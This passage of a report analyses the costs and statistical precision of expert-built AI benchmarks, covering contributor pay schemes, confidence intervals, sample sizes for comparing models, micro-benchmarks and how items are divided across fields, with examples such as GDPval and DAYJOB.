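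Producing training data and producing evaluations require nearly the same skills. According to Advisor Perspectives, contractors on these platforms sometimes write rubrics, which developers use both to train models and to evaluate them. Strict non-disclosure agreements cover the work, so an expert who writes a good rubric for a lab usually can't also give it to a public benchmark. ByteDance's expert platform, with about 3,000 members, supplies both training data and evaluations. Geng and colleagues also used medical experts for both, having them correct batches of 500 machine-written rubrics for a training set of about 50,000 questions and grade the 795 test cases.

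Developers have more incentive to spend specialist hours on training than on evaluation because they can see the return on training in a better model. An evaluation item only measures how good the model already is, and it loses much of its value if it leaks into training data.

### Fees per item, prizes, commissions and volunteers

Under an hourly rate, the buyer pays for slow work and rejected drafts, but the author has no reason to avoid difficult items or skimp on checking. A fee per item makes the budget predictable but rewards speed. ProMedical's physicians earned $8 an hour at the expected pace, but would have earned $16 an hour by rushing each comparison in 15 minutes. Geng and colleagues wanted depth rather than throughput, so to guard against haste they had physicians judge cases independently and a senior physician settle disagreements. Shi and colleagues paid Chinese lawyers a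 little over 100 RMB per question, which created a similar incentive.

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500, a total of $500,000. It also offered co-authorship of the paper to anyone with an accepted question. The prize money averages $200 per question in the final set, the same as the biology company paid for one answer. At least 1,950 of the 2,500 questions won no money, so the reward for most of the set was co-authorship.

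Those terms favour academic subjects over professional work, because authorship credit on a well-known paper matters a lot to a doctoral student and very little to a tax accountant. They also favour short questions, since a contributor with no guarantee of payment is unlikely to spend 20 hours assembling a realistic case file.

The organisers accepted only questions that leading models got wrong. A question with a wrong reference answer passes that test easily, because a model that answers it correctly is marked wrong. Contributors had a strong incentive to submit questions that models would get wrong, and much less incentive to look for their own mistakes. Only careful expert review can separate hard questions from faulty ones, and that brings back the cost that the prizes were meant to avoid.

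A buyer who commissions problems chooses the subject. The research group Epoch AI commissioned professional mathematicians to write original problems for FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. A buyer working this way can ask for more number theory if the set has too little, and can send a problem back for revision before paying. But someone has to fund the work and may want something in return. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and received access to most of the problems and solutions, although its own models were among those the set would test.

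Volunteers cost nothing to hire, but someone still has to review their drafts. If a reviewer spends half an hour on each draft and keeps one in five (assumed figures), each accepted item takes 2.5 hours of review, or $250 at $100 an hour. Volunteers also write about what interests them, so an organiser can ask for items on pension law but can't make anyone write them.

### Whether marketplaces have solved the problem

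The opposing view is that large marketplaces now let anyone order expert time. Mercor counts more than five million experts in its network (Foody, 2026, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*). Software also does much of the first screening. Contrary Research, an investor's research site, reports that Mercor had evaluated 468,000 applicants by February 2025 and that its AI interviews last 20 minutes. At that length, human interviewers would have needed about 156,000 hours to interview that many people. PYMNTS reports that experts now make up 30% of participants on Prolific, a British platform for data work.

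This view is right about the total number of hours. At the estimated 15,800 hours a day, Mercor's contractors would complete the 37,000 hours in the highest GDPval estimate in under two and a half days. A well-funded team that wants software engineers or general physicians can probably hire them.

The figure of five million is harder to accept as a count of working experts. Foody describes them as "getting paid", but if each worked one hour a week at $95, their pay would total almost $25 billion a year. That exceeds the company's $20 billion valuation in the same announcement. Most of these people have probably registered but work rarely, if at all.

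Mercor also has a direct interest in the claim, since it earns its money by supplying experts and evaluations to AI developers and other companies. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* finds that only 208 of 923 US occupations have a task with at least five benchmark prompts. The map leaves out private evaluations. Its finding also suits Mercor, which sells evaluations that could fill the gaps.

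The map covers five of seven legal occupations but only nine of 62 in education and libraries. Lawyers are among the most expensive experts on these platforms, so high rates can't explain the low coverage of education. Benchmarks seem to be built for fields where buyers expect to sell AI products, even when a marketplace supplies the experts.

Even when a team can buy more specialist hours, the hourly price may rise. Suppose it can get 1,000 hours from a small specialty at $100 an hour, but must offer everyone $150 an hour to get 2,000. The bill rises from $100,000 to $300,000, so the extra 1,000 hours cost $200 each.

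## How the number of items limits what a score can show

In the earlier worked example, $200,000 bought about 117 items. A model's score on those items is only an estimate of its ability. If the same authors had written 117 different items, the model would have scored somewhat higher or lower. The score depends more on which items the authors happened to write when there are fewer of them.

### The error in one model's score

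*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats a set's items as a random draw from a much larger, imaginary pool of similar items. A model's true score, p, is the share of that pool it would answer correctly, and its score on the set estimates p.

Suppose a grader marks each item 1 if right and 0 if wrong. The variance of a single mark, meaning its average squared distance from p, is p(1 − p). Averaging n independent marks divides the variance by n. The square root of the result is the standard error, which is the typical distance between the observed score and the true one:

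standard error = √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

About 95% of observed scores fall within 1.96 standard errors of p, so the usual 95% interval is the observed score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The table gives this interval for a model that gets half the items right. The hours and costs in the table use the rates assumed earlier, 17 hours per item and $100 an hour.

| Items | Standard error | 95% interval | Expert hours | Cost |
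|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7.1 points | ±13.9 points | 850 | $85,000 |
| 117 | 4.6 points | ±9.1 points | 1,989 | $198,900 |
| 220 (GDPval's public subset) | 3.4 points | ±6.6 points | 3,740 | $374,000 |
| 1,320 (GDPval's full set) | 1.4 points | ±2.7 points | 22,440 | $2,244,000 |

A model that gets 25 of 50 items right could have a true score anywhere from about 36% to 64%. This range is widest for scores near 50%, and at 90% it narrows to ±8.3 points for the same number of items.

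The interval narrows with the square root of the number of items, so halving it takes four times the items and therefore four times the expert hours. Going from ±13.9 points to ±6.9 takes 200 items instead of 50, which raises the cost from $85,000 to $340,000. CUAD, a real set mentioned in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025), consists of 510 contracts that law students labelled and experienced lawyers reviewed, at an estimated cost of $2 million. At the same cost per contract, four times as many would cost $8 million.

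Partial credit can narrow the interval without more items, because marks spread between 0 and 1 vary less than marks that are all 0 or 1. If item scores had a standard deviation of 0.25 (an assumed figure) instead of the 0.5 for pass-or-fail marks at p = 0.5, 50 items would give ±6.9 points, the same interval as 200 pass-or-fail items. Finley and colleagues give up this gain in DAYJOB by passing only attempts that meet every criterion, though a strict pass rate is probably closer to what an employer wants to know.

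The formula holds only for independent items. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026), scores on 100 mathematics problems had a standard deviation of 9.2 points when the problems came from 10 templates and 2.7 points when each problem came from its own template. A score for a single subject is also less precise than the overall score because it uses only that subject's items.

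### Why the usual interval fails on small sets

The 1.96 rule comes from the central limit theorem, which says that the average of many independent values follows a bell curve. With few items, the curve fits badly, especially when scores are close to 0% or 100%. Since p is unknown, people use the observed score in the formula instead. If a model gets 20 of 20 items right, the formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval containing only 100%, which wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty.

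Bowyer and colleagues simulated 80,000 small evaluations in which they knew the true score. With 100 items, the standard 95% interval contained the true score only 92.5% of the time, and less often with fewer items. The bootstrap, which estimates the error by repeatedly resampling the observed marks, also gave intervals that missed the true score too often.

They recommend the Wilson interval for pass-or-fail marks. It contains every value of p for which the observed score lies within 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error calculated from that p and not from the observed score. If s is the observed score and z is 1.96, its two ends are

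(s + z² ÷ 2n ± z√(s(1 − s) ÷ n + z² ÷ 4n²)) ÷ (1 + z² ÷ n)

| Items right | Usual interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 25 of 50 | 36.1% to 63.9% | 36.6% to 63.4% |
| 47 of 50 | 87.4% to 100.6% | 83.8% to 97.9% |
| 50 of 50 | 100% to 100% | 92.9% to 100% |
| 20 of 20 | 100% to 100% | 83.9% to 100% |

The two methods nearly agree for scores near 50%, so the ±13.9 points above is a fair guide there. They differ most for very good and very bad models.

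A Bayesian interval, calculated by treating every value of p as equally likely and then updating on the marks, works about as well. For 20 right answers out of 20, it runs from 83.9% to 99.9%. Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Bayesian approach for harder cases, such as grouped items or two models that answered the same questions, because they found no simple alternative that stayed accurate on small sets.

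### Comparing two models on the same items

A single score often means little, and most people use an evaluation set to find out which of two models is better. If both models answer the same items, having many hard items lowers both scores but mostly leaves the gap between them unchanged. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives an example using HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. For two models that each solve about half the problems, the gap has to reach 11 points to be statistically significant if the analysis ignores that both answered the same problems. Comparing them problem by problem lowers this threshold to 8 points.

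Only items that exactly one of the two models gets right help to separate them. Let d be the share of such items, and δ the true gap between the models' scores. On any item, one model's mark minus the other's is +1, 0 or −1. This difference averages δ and its square averages d, so its variance is d − δ², and the standard error of the measured gap over n items is √((d − δ²) ÷ n).

Researchers usually accept a 5% chance of declaring a gap where none exists, and want at least an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The 5% limit means that the observed gap must exceed 1.96 standard errors. For the observed gap to clear that bar 80% of the time, the true gap has to be another 0.84 standard errors higher, or 2.8 in total. Setting δ equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for n gives

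n ≈ 7.84 × (d − δ²) ÷ δ²

Suppose two models disagree on 20% of items and one scores 10 points higher. The higher-scoring model alone is right on 15% of items, and the other alone is right on 5%. The formula gives 7.84 × (0.2 − 0.01) ÷ 0.01, or about 149 items. A 5-point gap needs about 619. The table converts these item counts into hours and dollars, with d = 0.2 throughout and the same assumed rates.

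| True gap | Items needed | Expert hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 points | 62 | 1,054 | $105,400 |
| 10 points | 149 | 2,533 | $253,300 |
| 5 points | 619 | 10,523 | $1,052,300 |
| 3 points | 1,734 | 29,478 | $2,947,800 |

The same formula gives the smallest gap that a set of a given size can reliably detect. With d = 0.2, that gap is 16.5 points for 50 items, 11.2 for the 117 items that $200,000 buys, 8.3 for 220 and 3.4 for 1,320.

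Miller advises that new sets contain at least 1,000 questions, based on an example in which detecting a 3-point gap takes 969. The example seems to contain an error, because under its own assumptions the variance of the difference should be 1/12, not 1/9, which lowers the number to about 727. Most expert-built sets have far fewer questions than either figure.

Assuming a 20% disagreement rate is reasonable. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models across many evaluation sets and found that the variance of the difference is usually close to p(1 − p), where p is the accuracy of either model. This variance is 0.2 for models that score around 72% and 0.25 for models near 50%. At 0.25, detecting a 10-point gap takes 196 items instead of 149.

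Closely related models disagree on fewer items. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, gathered 1,707 comparisons between language models and compressed versions of them, which take less memory to run. The median disagreement was 12%. It was about 5% on GPQA and 14% on MMLU, although GPQA is the harder test, so a set's difficulty is a poor guide to how many items a comparison needs. Two versions can also disagree when their scores are equal. The scores were identical in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of these the two versions got different items right.

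The normal approximation is also unreliable here on very small sets. The free software library *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) switches to an exact test when two models disagree on fewer than 25 items. The test calculates how often a fair coin would split the disagreements at least as unevenly as the models did. If two models disagree on 10 of 50 items, one of them has to be right on at least nine of those ten for the gap to be significant at the 5% level. With five or fewer disagreements, the gap isn't significant even if the same model is right on all of them. The smallest gap that can be significant on 50 items is therefore six items, or 12 percentage points.

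Small test sets lead to exaggerated findings. If one model is truly 5 points better, any significant result in its favour on a 50-item set shows a lead at least 2.4 times the true one. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) warned about this in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*. One language test they examined had 147 items and could reliably detect only gaps of about 5.3 points or more, while the papers claiming a new best result on it reported an average improvement of 1.7 points.

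To show that two models are equally good, a team has to choose a margin in advance and show that the gap lies inside it. Finding no significant gap on a small set isn't enough. With d = 0.2, Singh's formula gives about 495 items for a margin of 5 points and about 3,090 for a margin of 2 points. Both figures assume that the true gap is zero, and any real difference raises them.

Ranking many models is harder still, because each extra comparison is another chance of finding a difference that isn't real. Chandrahas re-examined the published scores of nine models on MMLU's 14,042 test questions and corrected for all 36 pairwise comparisons. Three of the eight gaps between adjacent models, of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points, were not significant. Only overall scores were available, so the test could not compare the models question by question, which might have separated more of them. Even so, a set of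 a few hundred items can't be relied on to rank closely matched models correctly.

### What repeated attempts can and cannot do

Language models often give different answers to the same question, so a score also depends on luck within each item. Running the model several times on every item and averaging the marks reduces this luck, and with an automatic grader it takes no expert hours. With K attempts per item,

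variance of the score = (variance between items + variance within items ÷ K) ÷ n

More attempts per item reduce only the part of the variance that is divided by K. Miller works through a case in which a model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across items, so the variance between items is 1/12 and the variance within them is 1/6. The table applies these values to a set of 50 items. Its last column gives the effective sample size, the number of independent items, each tried once, that would give the same precision.

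| Attempts per item | 95% interval | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±13.9 points | 50 |
| 2 | ±11.3 points | 75 |
| 4 | ±9.8 points | 100 |
| 10 | ±8.8 points | 125 |
| No limit | ±8.0 points | 150 |

In this example, attempting each item four times narrows the interval as much as adding 50 items, which would cost $85,000 to write. Beyond four attempts the gains shrink quickly, and no number of attempts gets the interval below ±8.0 points. A team that treated ten attempts at 50 items as 500 separate items would report ±4.4 points, half the correct figure.

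Repeated runs help more when comparing two similar models, because pairing their results on each item already removes much of the variation between items. Wang estimates that pairing and averaging together reduce the smallest significant gap on HumanEval from 8 points to between 2 and 4. In a comparison of two training runs on 500 software tasks, averaging each model's scores over five successive saved versions raised the gap from 1.7 standard errors to 3.5.

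Lowering a model's temperature, which controls how random its answers are, is not a good substitute. The model may then always pass an item it used to get right 60% of the time, and always fail one it used to get right 40% of the time. In one of Miller's examples, this removes all the variance within items but triples the variance between them, so the total variance stays the same.

Running a model on each item more times gives a more precise measure of how it does on those items. That is enough if only those items matter, but an expert-built set is usually meant to represent a much larger body of work, and repeated attempts don't show how the model would do on tasks outside the set. They also can't correct for a wrong reference answer.

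### Whether careful selection can rescue a small set

Some researchers have tried to replace a large evaluation set with a micro-benchmark, a small subset picked so that models' scores on it match their scores on the whole set. Earlier work suggested that as few as 10 examples could be enough. Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025) tested how far this is true in *How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*

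They used existing results from several hundred models on MMLU, MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of reasoning tasks) and GPQA. In each trial they split a set in half and picked between 10 and 1,000 examples from one half, or at most 200 for GPQA, using the results of up to 300 models to choose them. They then checked whether 50 other models ranked in the same order on the chosen examples as on the full half, and averaged over 50 trials.

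The study compared four ways of choosing examples with two kinds of random sampling. Anchor Points groups examples on which models' confidence rises and falls together, and takes the central example from each group. tinyBenchmarks statistically estimates how hard each question is and how able each model is, then picks examples that represent the range. Of the other two methods, one spreads its choices across levels of model confidence and the other makes the examples as varied as possible.

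Their main measure, the minimum detectable ability difference (MDAD), is the smallest gap between two models on the full set at which the micro-benchmark puts the better model ahead at least 80% of the time. An MDAD of 5 means the micro-benchmark usually orders two models correctly if they are at least 5 points apart on the full set, and is unreliable for closer pairs.

With only 10 examples, no method could reliably rank models less than 3 points apart on MMLU, 3.5 on MMLU-Pro, 6 on BIG-Bench Hard or 6.5 on GPQA. Anchor Points achieved most of these minimum gaps. On MMLU, tinyBenchmarks needed a gap of 12.5 points and random sampling needed 20.

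Choosing examples carefully helped less as the subsets grew. On MMLU-Pro, 50 random examples had an MDAD of 6.6 points, compared with 4.1 for Anchor Points and 5.2 for tinyBenchmarks. With 100 examples, the MDAD was 4.4 for random sampling and 3.7 for the other two methods. Distinguishing models about 2 points apart often took as many as 250 examples, and by then random sampling did about as well as the selection methods. With 1,000 examples, Anchor Points did worst, possibly because its groups had become very uneven in size.

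Models of similar size are especially hard to separate. Among 32 models with 8 billion parameters each, about half of all pairs were within 5 points of each other on MMLU-Pro. With 25 examples, every method had an MDAD of at least 5, so none could reliably order those pairs.

MDAD is also a lenient standard, since it requires only the right order, not a statistically significant gap. Getting the order right 80% of the time requires a true gap of 0.84 standard errors, while the earlier formula requires 2.8. A significance test therefore needs roughly 11 times as many items to detect the same gap.

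Later studies broadly agree, but they differ on how many items random sampling needs to catch up. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) found that it needs about 50 on one safety set. In *Random Is Almost Enough?*, Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found that across 70 benchmarks, most random subsets give small errors but a few give large ones. To avoid the large errors, they draw many random subsets and keep the one on which a few cheap models score closest to their average on a larger pool. On text benchmarks, this cut the average error from 3.5 points to 2.9.

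Selecting items can also fail on the models people most want to test. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) reports an experiment that chose examples using weaker models and then tested them on the strongest 30% of models. Random sampling beat every selection method except one, and its results overlapped with that method's. A team building a set today faces the same situation, because it can try its items only on existing models.

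A more basic obstacle for expert-built sets is that all these methods require a large finished set and the results of many models on it. Picking the best 50 items out of 500 means paying specialists to write all 500, which costs $850,000 at the assumed rates, and a team that already has 500 items gets more precise scores by using them all. Selection reduces the computing and grading costs of each run, but not the hours needed to build the set.

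Dropping uninformative drafts has the same problem. Suppose two models disagree on 20% of drafts and score 5 points apart, and a filter removes half the drafts, all ones where the models agree. Disagreement among the remaining items doubles to 40% and the gap doubles to 10 points, so the set needs 306 items instead of 619. But specialists still have to write 612 drafts to end up with 306.

### When a small set is enough

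Detecting a large gap between two models takes few items. If the models disagree on 30% of items and one is 20 points better, about 51 items, costing around $87,000, are enough to detect the difference. Gaps are often large when a small model is compared with a much larger one. Yauney and colleagues found that when they paired a model of about 7 billion parameters with one of about 70 billion, only 6.9% of pairs were within 5 points of each other. They conclude that even 10 well-chosen examples can give a general sense of how good a model is.

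Fifty items can also show that a model is far from ready for a job. If it fails all 50, the Wilson interval puts its true success rate below about 7%. Showing that a model is highly reliable is much harder, because even a perfect score on 50 items is consistent with a true success rate as low as 93%.

Another argument for small sets of very difficult tasks is that a model can't pass them by guessing. A model that solved a single important open problem would impress everyone. Wang accepts this but points out that such successes are rare by definition, so most runs of these sets reveal nothing. Once models start solving some of the tasks, comparing the models takes as many items as on any other set.

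The best argument for a small set is that its items may be sound. Adding items reduces random error but doesn't correct faulty items. Suppose 15% of the items in a set of 5,000 have wrong reference answers (an assumed share), so correct answers to those items are marked wrong. A model whose true score is 90% would get about 76.5%, with an interval of ±1.2 points, which excludes the true score. If the same model got 45 of 50 sound items right, the Wilson interval would run from 79% to 96%, which is wide but contains the true score. Faults on this scale are plausible, given how many apparent model errors Ansari and colleagues traced to the physics sets themselves. Faulty items distort comparisons between models less, since both models lose marks on the same items. In this example, a 10-point gap would shrink to 8.5.

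Specialists can also learn more from each item than whether the model passed. Wang compares this with a job interview, where a few hard questions are informative because the interviewer sees how the candidate reaches an answer. A specialist could read 50 of a model's answers in full, but probably not 5,000.

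## Spending a fixed budget on deeper items or on wider coverage

The sample sizes worked out so far all serve a single score. A hospital choosing a model wants to know how it does in medicine, and a law firm wants to know how it does in law, so each needs enough items in its own field. A cell is one subject, occupation or task type for which somebody wants a separate score. With a fixed number of expert hours, the builders of a set face this constraint:

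total hours = cells × items per cell × hours per item

A team can spend more hours on each item, which allows longer, more realistic tasks and closer checking, or it can widen coverage by adding cells. On a fixed budget, either choice leaves fewer items in each cell unless the team cuts back on the other.

### One budget spent three ways

Suppose a team has 10,000 expert hours, which cost $1 million at $100 an hour. The table shows three ways to use them, based on the 17-hour item from the earlier example and a simpler item that takes four hours to build. The 95% intervals are for a model that gets half the items right. The detectable gap is calculated, as before, by assuming that two models disagree on 20% of items.

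| Design | Items in total | Items per subject | Interval per subject | Smallest detectable gap per subject | Interval for the overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 subjects, 17-hour items | 588 | About 15 | ±26 points | None | ±4 points |
| 40 subjects, 4-hour items | 2,500 | About 62 | ±12 points | 15 points | ±2 points |
| 4 subjects, 17-hour items | 588 | About 147 | ±8 points | 10 points | ±4 points |

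Fifteen items are too few for a subject score. If two models' results differ on a fifth of the items, they differ on only three, and even if one model gets all three right, the difference is not statistically significant. A list of 40 such scores would also look far more informative than it is, because a model equally good at all 40 subjects would show a gap of more than 50 points between its best and worst scores by chance alone.

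Replacing 17-hour items with four-hour items halves the width of the confidence interval, because the team can produce about four times as many in the same hours. This only helps if the simpler items still measure the skill the team cares about. If the team keeps the 17-hour items, it can get usable scores for four subjects by dropping the other 36.

Wider coverage also takes time that the equation leaves out, because somebody has to find and vet authors and reviewers for each new subject. If that takes 50 hours per subject (again assumed), 40 subjects take 2,000 hours before anyone writes an item. The 17-hour design then has about 12 items per subject and an interval of ±29 points. Four subjects take only 200 hours, which barely changes their interval.

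### How to divide items among fields

The table gives every subject the same number of items. Survey statisticians have a better rule for cases where only the overall score matters. They call each group in a population a stratum, and here a stratum is a field. SAS's *The SURVEYSELECT Procedure*, the manual for a sampling program, gives the rule with costs included:

items in a field ∝ weight × spread ÷ √(cost per item)

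A field's weight is its share of the overall score, and its spread is the standard deviation of marks within it. For pass-or-fail marks, the spread is 0.5 for a model that gets half the items right and 0.3 for one that gets 90% right.

The rule comes from finding the field where one more hour would most improve the precision of the overall score. A field with weight w, spread s and n items adds w²s² ÷ n to the variance of that score. One more item takes c hours and reduces this variance by about w²s² ÷ n², so the reduction per hour is about w²s² ÷ (n²c). If this is larger in one field than in another, moving hours to that field makes the overall score more precise. The best split equalizes the reduction per hour across fields, which happens when n is proportional to ws ÷ √c.

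An example shows how this affects a field whose items take many hours. Suppose customer service makes up 60% of the overall score and takes four hours per item, accounting makes up 30% and takes nine, and oncology makes up 10% and takes 25. Suppose also that the spread is 0.5 in every field and the team has 1,300 hours.

| How the team divides the hours | Customer service | Accounting | Oncology | Overall score |
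|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the overall score | 150 items, ±8 | 50 items, ±14 | 10 items, ±31 | ±7.1 |
| Items in proportion to weight | 103 items, ±10 | 51 items, ±14 | 17 items, ±24 | ±7.5 |
| Equal items in every field | 34 items, ±17 | 34 items, ±17 | 34 items, ±17 | ±11.4 |
| Half the hours by the best rule, half on equal items | 92 items, ±10 | 42 items, ±15 | 22 items, ±21 | ±7.9 |

Under the best rule for the overall score, oncology gets only 10 of 210 items because it has a small weight and its items take more hours. This is sensible if only the overall score matters, since oncology makes up a tenth of it and even a large error there has little effect on the total. But a hospital that wants the oncology score gets an interval of ±31 points. Giving every field the same number of items narrows that interval to ±17 points, but oncology then takes about two-thirds of the hours and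 the overall score becomes much less precise.

This problem is older than AI evaluation. *Model-assisted optimal allocation for planned domains using composite estimation*, published by Statistics Canada, notes that general-purpose surveys often don't give precise enough estimates for the smaller groups within them. A textbook chapter, *Chapter 3 Stratification*, recommends splitting part of the sample equally among the groups and dividing the rest by weight or by the optimal rule, much like the last row of the table. Here that compromise cuts the oncology interval by a third and reduces overall precision by less than a point.

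A team that has promised a score for every field can start from the precision it needs. *On sample allocation for efficient domain estimation* (2012) sets a tolerance for each group and for the whole population, then searches for the smallest total sample that meets them all. In the oncology example, a precision of ±15 points in every field requires 43 items per field, or 1,634 hours. With 40 subjects and 17 hours per item, ±10 points requires 97 items per subject, or about 66,000 hours.

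Departing from the optimal rule usually makes little difference. *Chapter 3 Stratification* describes the optimal rule's gain over proportional allocation as small, and in the example the gain is 0.4 points. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) compared several rules for choosing which questions in a general-knowledge set to label. The squared error was about 91% of that of simple random sampling with equal and proportional splits, and about 84% with a rule that also used estimates of the spread.

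The spread is also unknown until somebody has graded some answers. *TS-Neyman* (2026) proposes estimating it as labels come in and sending later labels where they seem most useful. This suits a team with a large pool of ungraded inputs better than one that has to commission every item in advance. The spread depends on the model too. If today's best model scores 90% in a field, its spread there is low, but a weaker model's is high, so no single split of the budget is optimal for every model on a leaderboard.

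### GDPval and DAYJOB

OpenAI's GDPval is a broad design, covering 44 occupations that together earn about $3 trillion a year. Patwardhan and colleagues started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. In each sector, they chose the mostly digital occupations with the largest total wages, normally five. They had GPT-4o label every task that O\*NET lists for an occupation as digital or not. An occupation qualified if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, weighted by relevance, importance and frequency.

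With 30 tasks per occupation, GDPval's estimate of a model's success rate in each occupation has a margin of error of about ±18 points. The public subset has five tasks per occupation, which widens the margin to about ±44 points. A model that succeeds on three of those five could have a true success rate from 23% to 88%. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (2026) also concludes that five public cases are too few to cover an occupation.

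Patwardhan and colleagues publish results by occupation from the public subset. They ran each model three times per task and had three people grade each output, for nine comparisons per task. But repeated attempts don't remove the error that comes from having few tasks. With the variances from Miller's example, three attempts at each of five tasks still leave a margin of error of about ±33 points. To get within ±10 points for every occupation from single attempts, GDPval would need about 4,300 tasks. At the 11 to 28 hours per task estimated earlier, those would take between 47,000 and 120,000 expert hours.

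DAYJOB, from the data company Surge AI, puts depth ahead of coverage. It started with only healthcare and finance, and its tasks leave much more for the model to work out than GDPval's do. The table uses Finley and colleagues' comparison of DAYJOB with GDPval's public subset. Their word and file counts for finance describe the 50 tasks they released. The hours are estimates of how long a task takes to do, not to build.

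| | GDPval, public subset | DAYJOB, healthcare | DAYJOB, finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks per field | 5 in each of 44 occupations | 50 | 80 |
| Interval per field | ±44 points | ±14 points | ±11 points |
| Average length of request | 337 words | 49 words | 81 words |
| Average input files per task | 1.2 | 19.8 | 25.7 |
| Average hours to do a task | 6.7 | 13.6 | 16.6 |
| Total hours of work per field | About 34 | 680 | About 1,330 |

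DAYJOB's short requests and large folders are deliberate. The requests resemble a message from a colleague, and the folders mix the relevant documents with stale, conflicting and irrelevant ones. In one healthcare task, seven of the nine PDFs are administrative forms. GDPval's requests, by contrast, explain where to look and what to produce, and 43% of its public tasks have no input file.

This can reveal mistakes that a fully specified task would hide. In the fund-reporting task described earlier, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol found two minor pricing exceptions worth a net $132,000 and rightly recommended holding the reports. It then stated that it had found nothing else to stop the release, missing the $25.7 million error. In the urgent-care task, the same model noted that neck pain with facial weakness could have a vascular cause, but did not challenge the diagnosis it had been given. A direct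 question about the larger error or the vascular cause would have pointed the model to the problem.

When Patwardhan and colleagues cut GDPval's prompts to 42% of their original length, removing hints about where to find data and how to approach the problem, GPT-5 did worse. Specifying a task fully makes it easier to grade, but it also leaves the model less to work out for itself.

DAYJOB still has few tasks for each specialty within a field. Its 50 healthcare tasks include discharge decisions, pharmacy work, insurance appeals, medical coding and privacy audits. In October 2026 Surge AI, where Finley and colleagues work, added 50 tax tasks with a median of 30 files each. These cover eight areas of practice, from partnerships to international tax, or about six tasks per area. A firm that handles only estates and trusts would learn little more from six tasks than it would learn about an occupation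 from GDPval's five.

Surge AI has also built a broad, thin set, *GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026), which has 70 spreadsheet requests from 13 domains, about five per domain, and 791 rubric criteria. Its main result is a single ranking of models by the share of attempts that meet every criterion, led by Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 38.3%. This is a reasonable use of the set, because 70 items are enough to estimate, with a wide margin of error, which model handles professional workbooks best overall, though the results reveal little about any one profession.

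### How much work existing benchmarks cover

Builders need to know which fields lack items before deciding where to add them. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, matched 72,342 tasks from 43 benchmarks to the occupations and activities in O\*NET. GDPval's 220 public tasks covered 47.8% of job domains and 58.5% of skills, the best overall coverage of any set. WebShop, an online-shopping set with 12,251 tasks, covered 8.7% of domains and 12.2% of skills. Size is therefore a poor guide to coverage, because thousands of similar items all fall within the same few domains and skills.

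In this analysis, a domain counts as covered if at least one task involves it. That is a reasonable way to find domains with no tasks, but one task can't measure a model's ability across a whole domain.

Mercor, the expert marketplace, uses a stricter definition of coverage for its benchmark map. It had a language model match each prompt in 29 benchmarks to every O\*NET task the prompt seemed to represent. A task counts as covered if it has at least five prompts, and an occupation counts if at least one of its tasks is covered. By this measure, the benchmarks cover 924 of 18,797 tasks, about 5%, and 208 of 923 occupations, about 23%.

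The occupation figure is much higher because an occupation counts as covered if even one of its tasks is covered. O\*NET lists about 20 tasks per occupation, and covered occupations average between four and five covered tasks. Mercor also estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage. That figure relies on another language model's rough estimates of how workers divide their time.

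Mercor calls the results provisional, and several of its choices lower the figures. It left out benchmarks that the best models have nearly mastered, benchmarks that only ask questions, and most sets with fewer than 25 public tasks. It also limited the number of benchmarks per job family so that software engineering wouldn't dominate. A complete list would show more coverage, but Mercor acknowledges it is hard to say how much more.

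The map's threshold of five prompts per task is low. Five prompts give an interval of about ±44 points, so most researchers wouldn't accept them as a measurement of how well a model does a task. Far fewer tasks would count if the threshold were the 97 items needed for ±10 points.

Mercor has a commercial interest in these gaps and describes human expertise as the bottleneck in automating work. Its map also includes its own APEX benchmarks, whose prompts outsiders can't see. This doesn't make the map wrong, and Wang and colleagues, who work at two universities, also found large gaps. But Mercor chose the 29 benchmarks, the threshold and the limits per job family, and different choices would change the headline figure.

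Legal work makes up only 0.3% of the benchmark examples that Wang and colleagues counted, yet Mercor's map covers five of seven legal occupations. Both can be true because a small number of legal tasks can cover a few occupations and still be a tiny share of a collection full of programming problems. Mercor also finds that benchmarks cover lawyers' tasks heavily but those of legal secretaries and court clerks very little.

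### Which work drops out when hours are short

Wang and colleagues attribute the gaps in coverage largely to "methodological convenience", meaning that benchmark builders prefer work with instructions that are easy to write down and answers that are easy to check. Wang and colleagues estimate that 88% of management work is digital, but only 1.4% of benchmark examples involve it. Judging whether a manager set the right priorities takes more expert time than running a program's tests.

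GDPval shows that a large budget doesn't remove this pressure. Patwardhan and colleagues restricted it to self-contained computer work, and excluded tasks that need extensive tacit knowledge, personal data, proprietary software or communication with other people. Each of these would add hours to an item:

- Tacit knowledge is what a professional knows from experience without having written it down. An author has to put it into words before a grader can apply it, and anything that goes into the prompt gives the model help that a worker wouldn't get.
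- Private data has to be removed or replaced by hand. In a folder of 20 files, an invented patient or client has to stay consistent in every one.
- Work with other people needs somebody to play the client or colleague each time a model attempts the task. A language model can play the part, but then experts have to check that it behaves realistically.
- Work with long waits, such as following a patient for months or negotiating with a tax authority, doesn't fit into a test that has to finish. DAYJOB stops each attempt after six hours and tells the model not to ask for clarification.

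A team short of specialist hours can avoid all this work by choosing a task with only one request and a few files. Each such choice is reasonable, but together they bias the set toward tasks of that kind.

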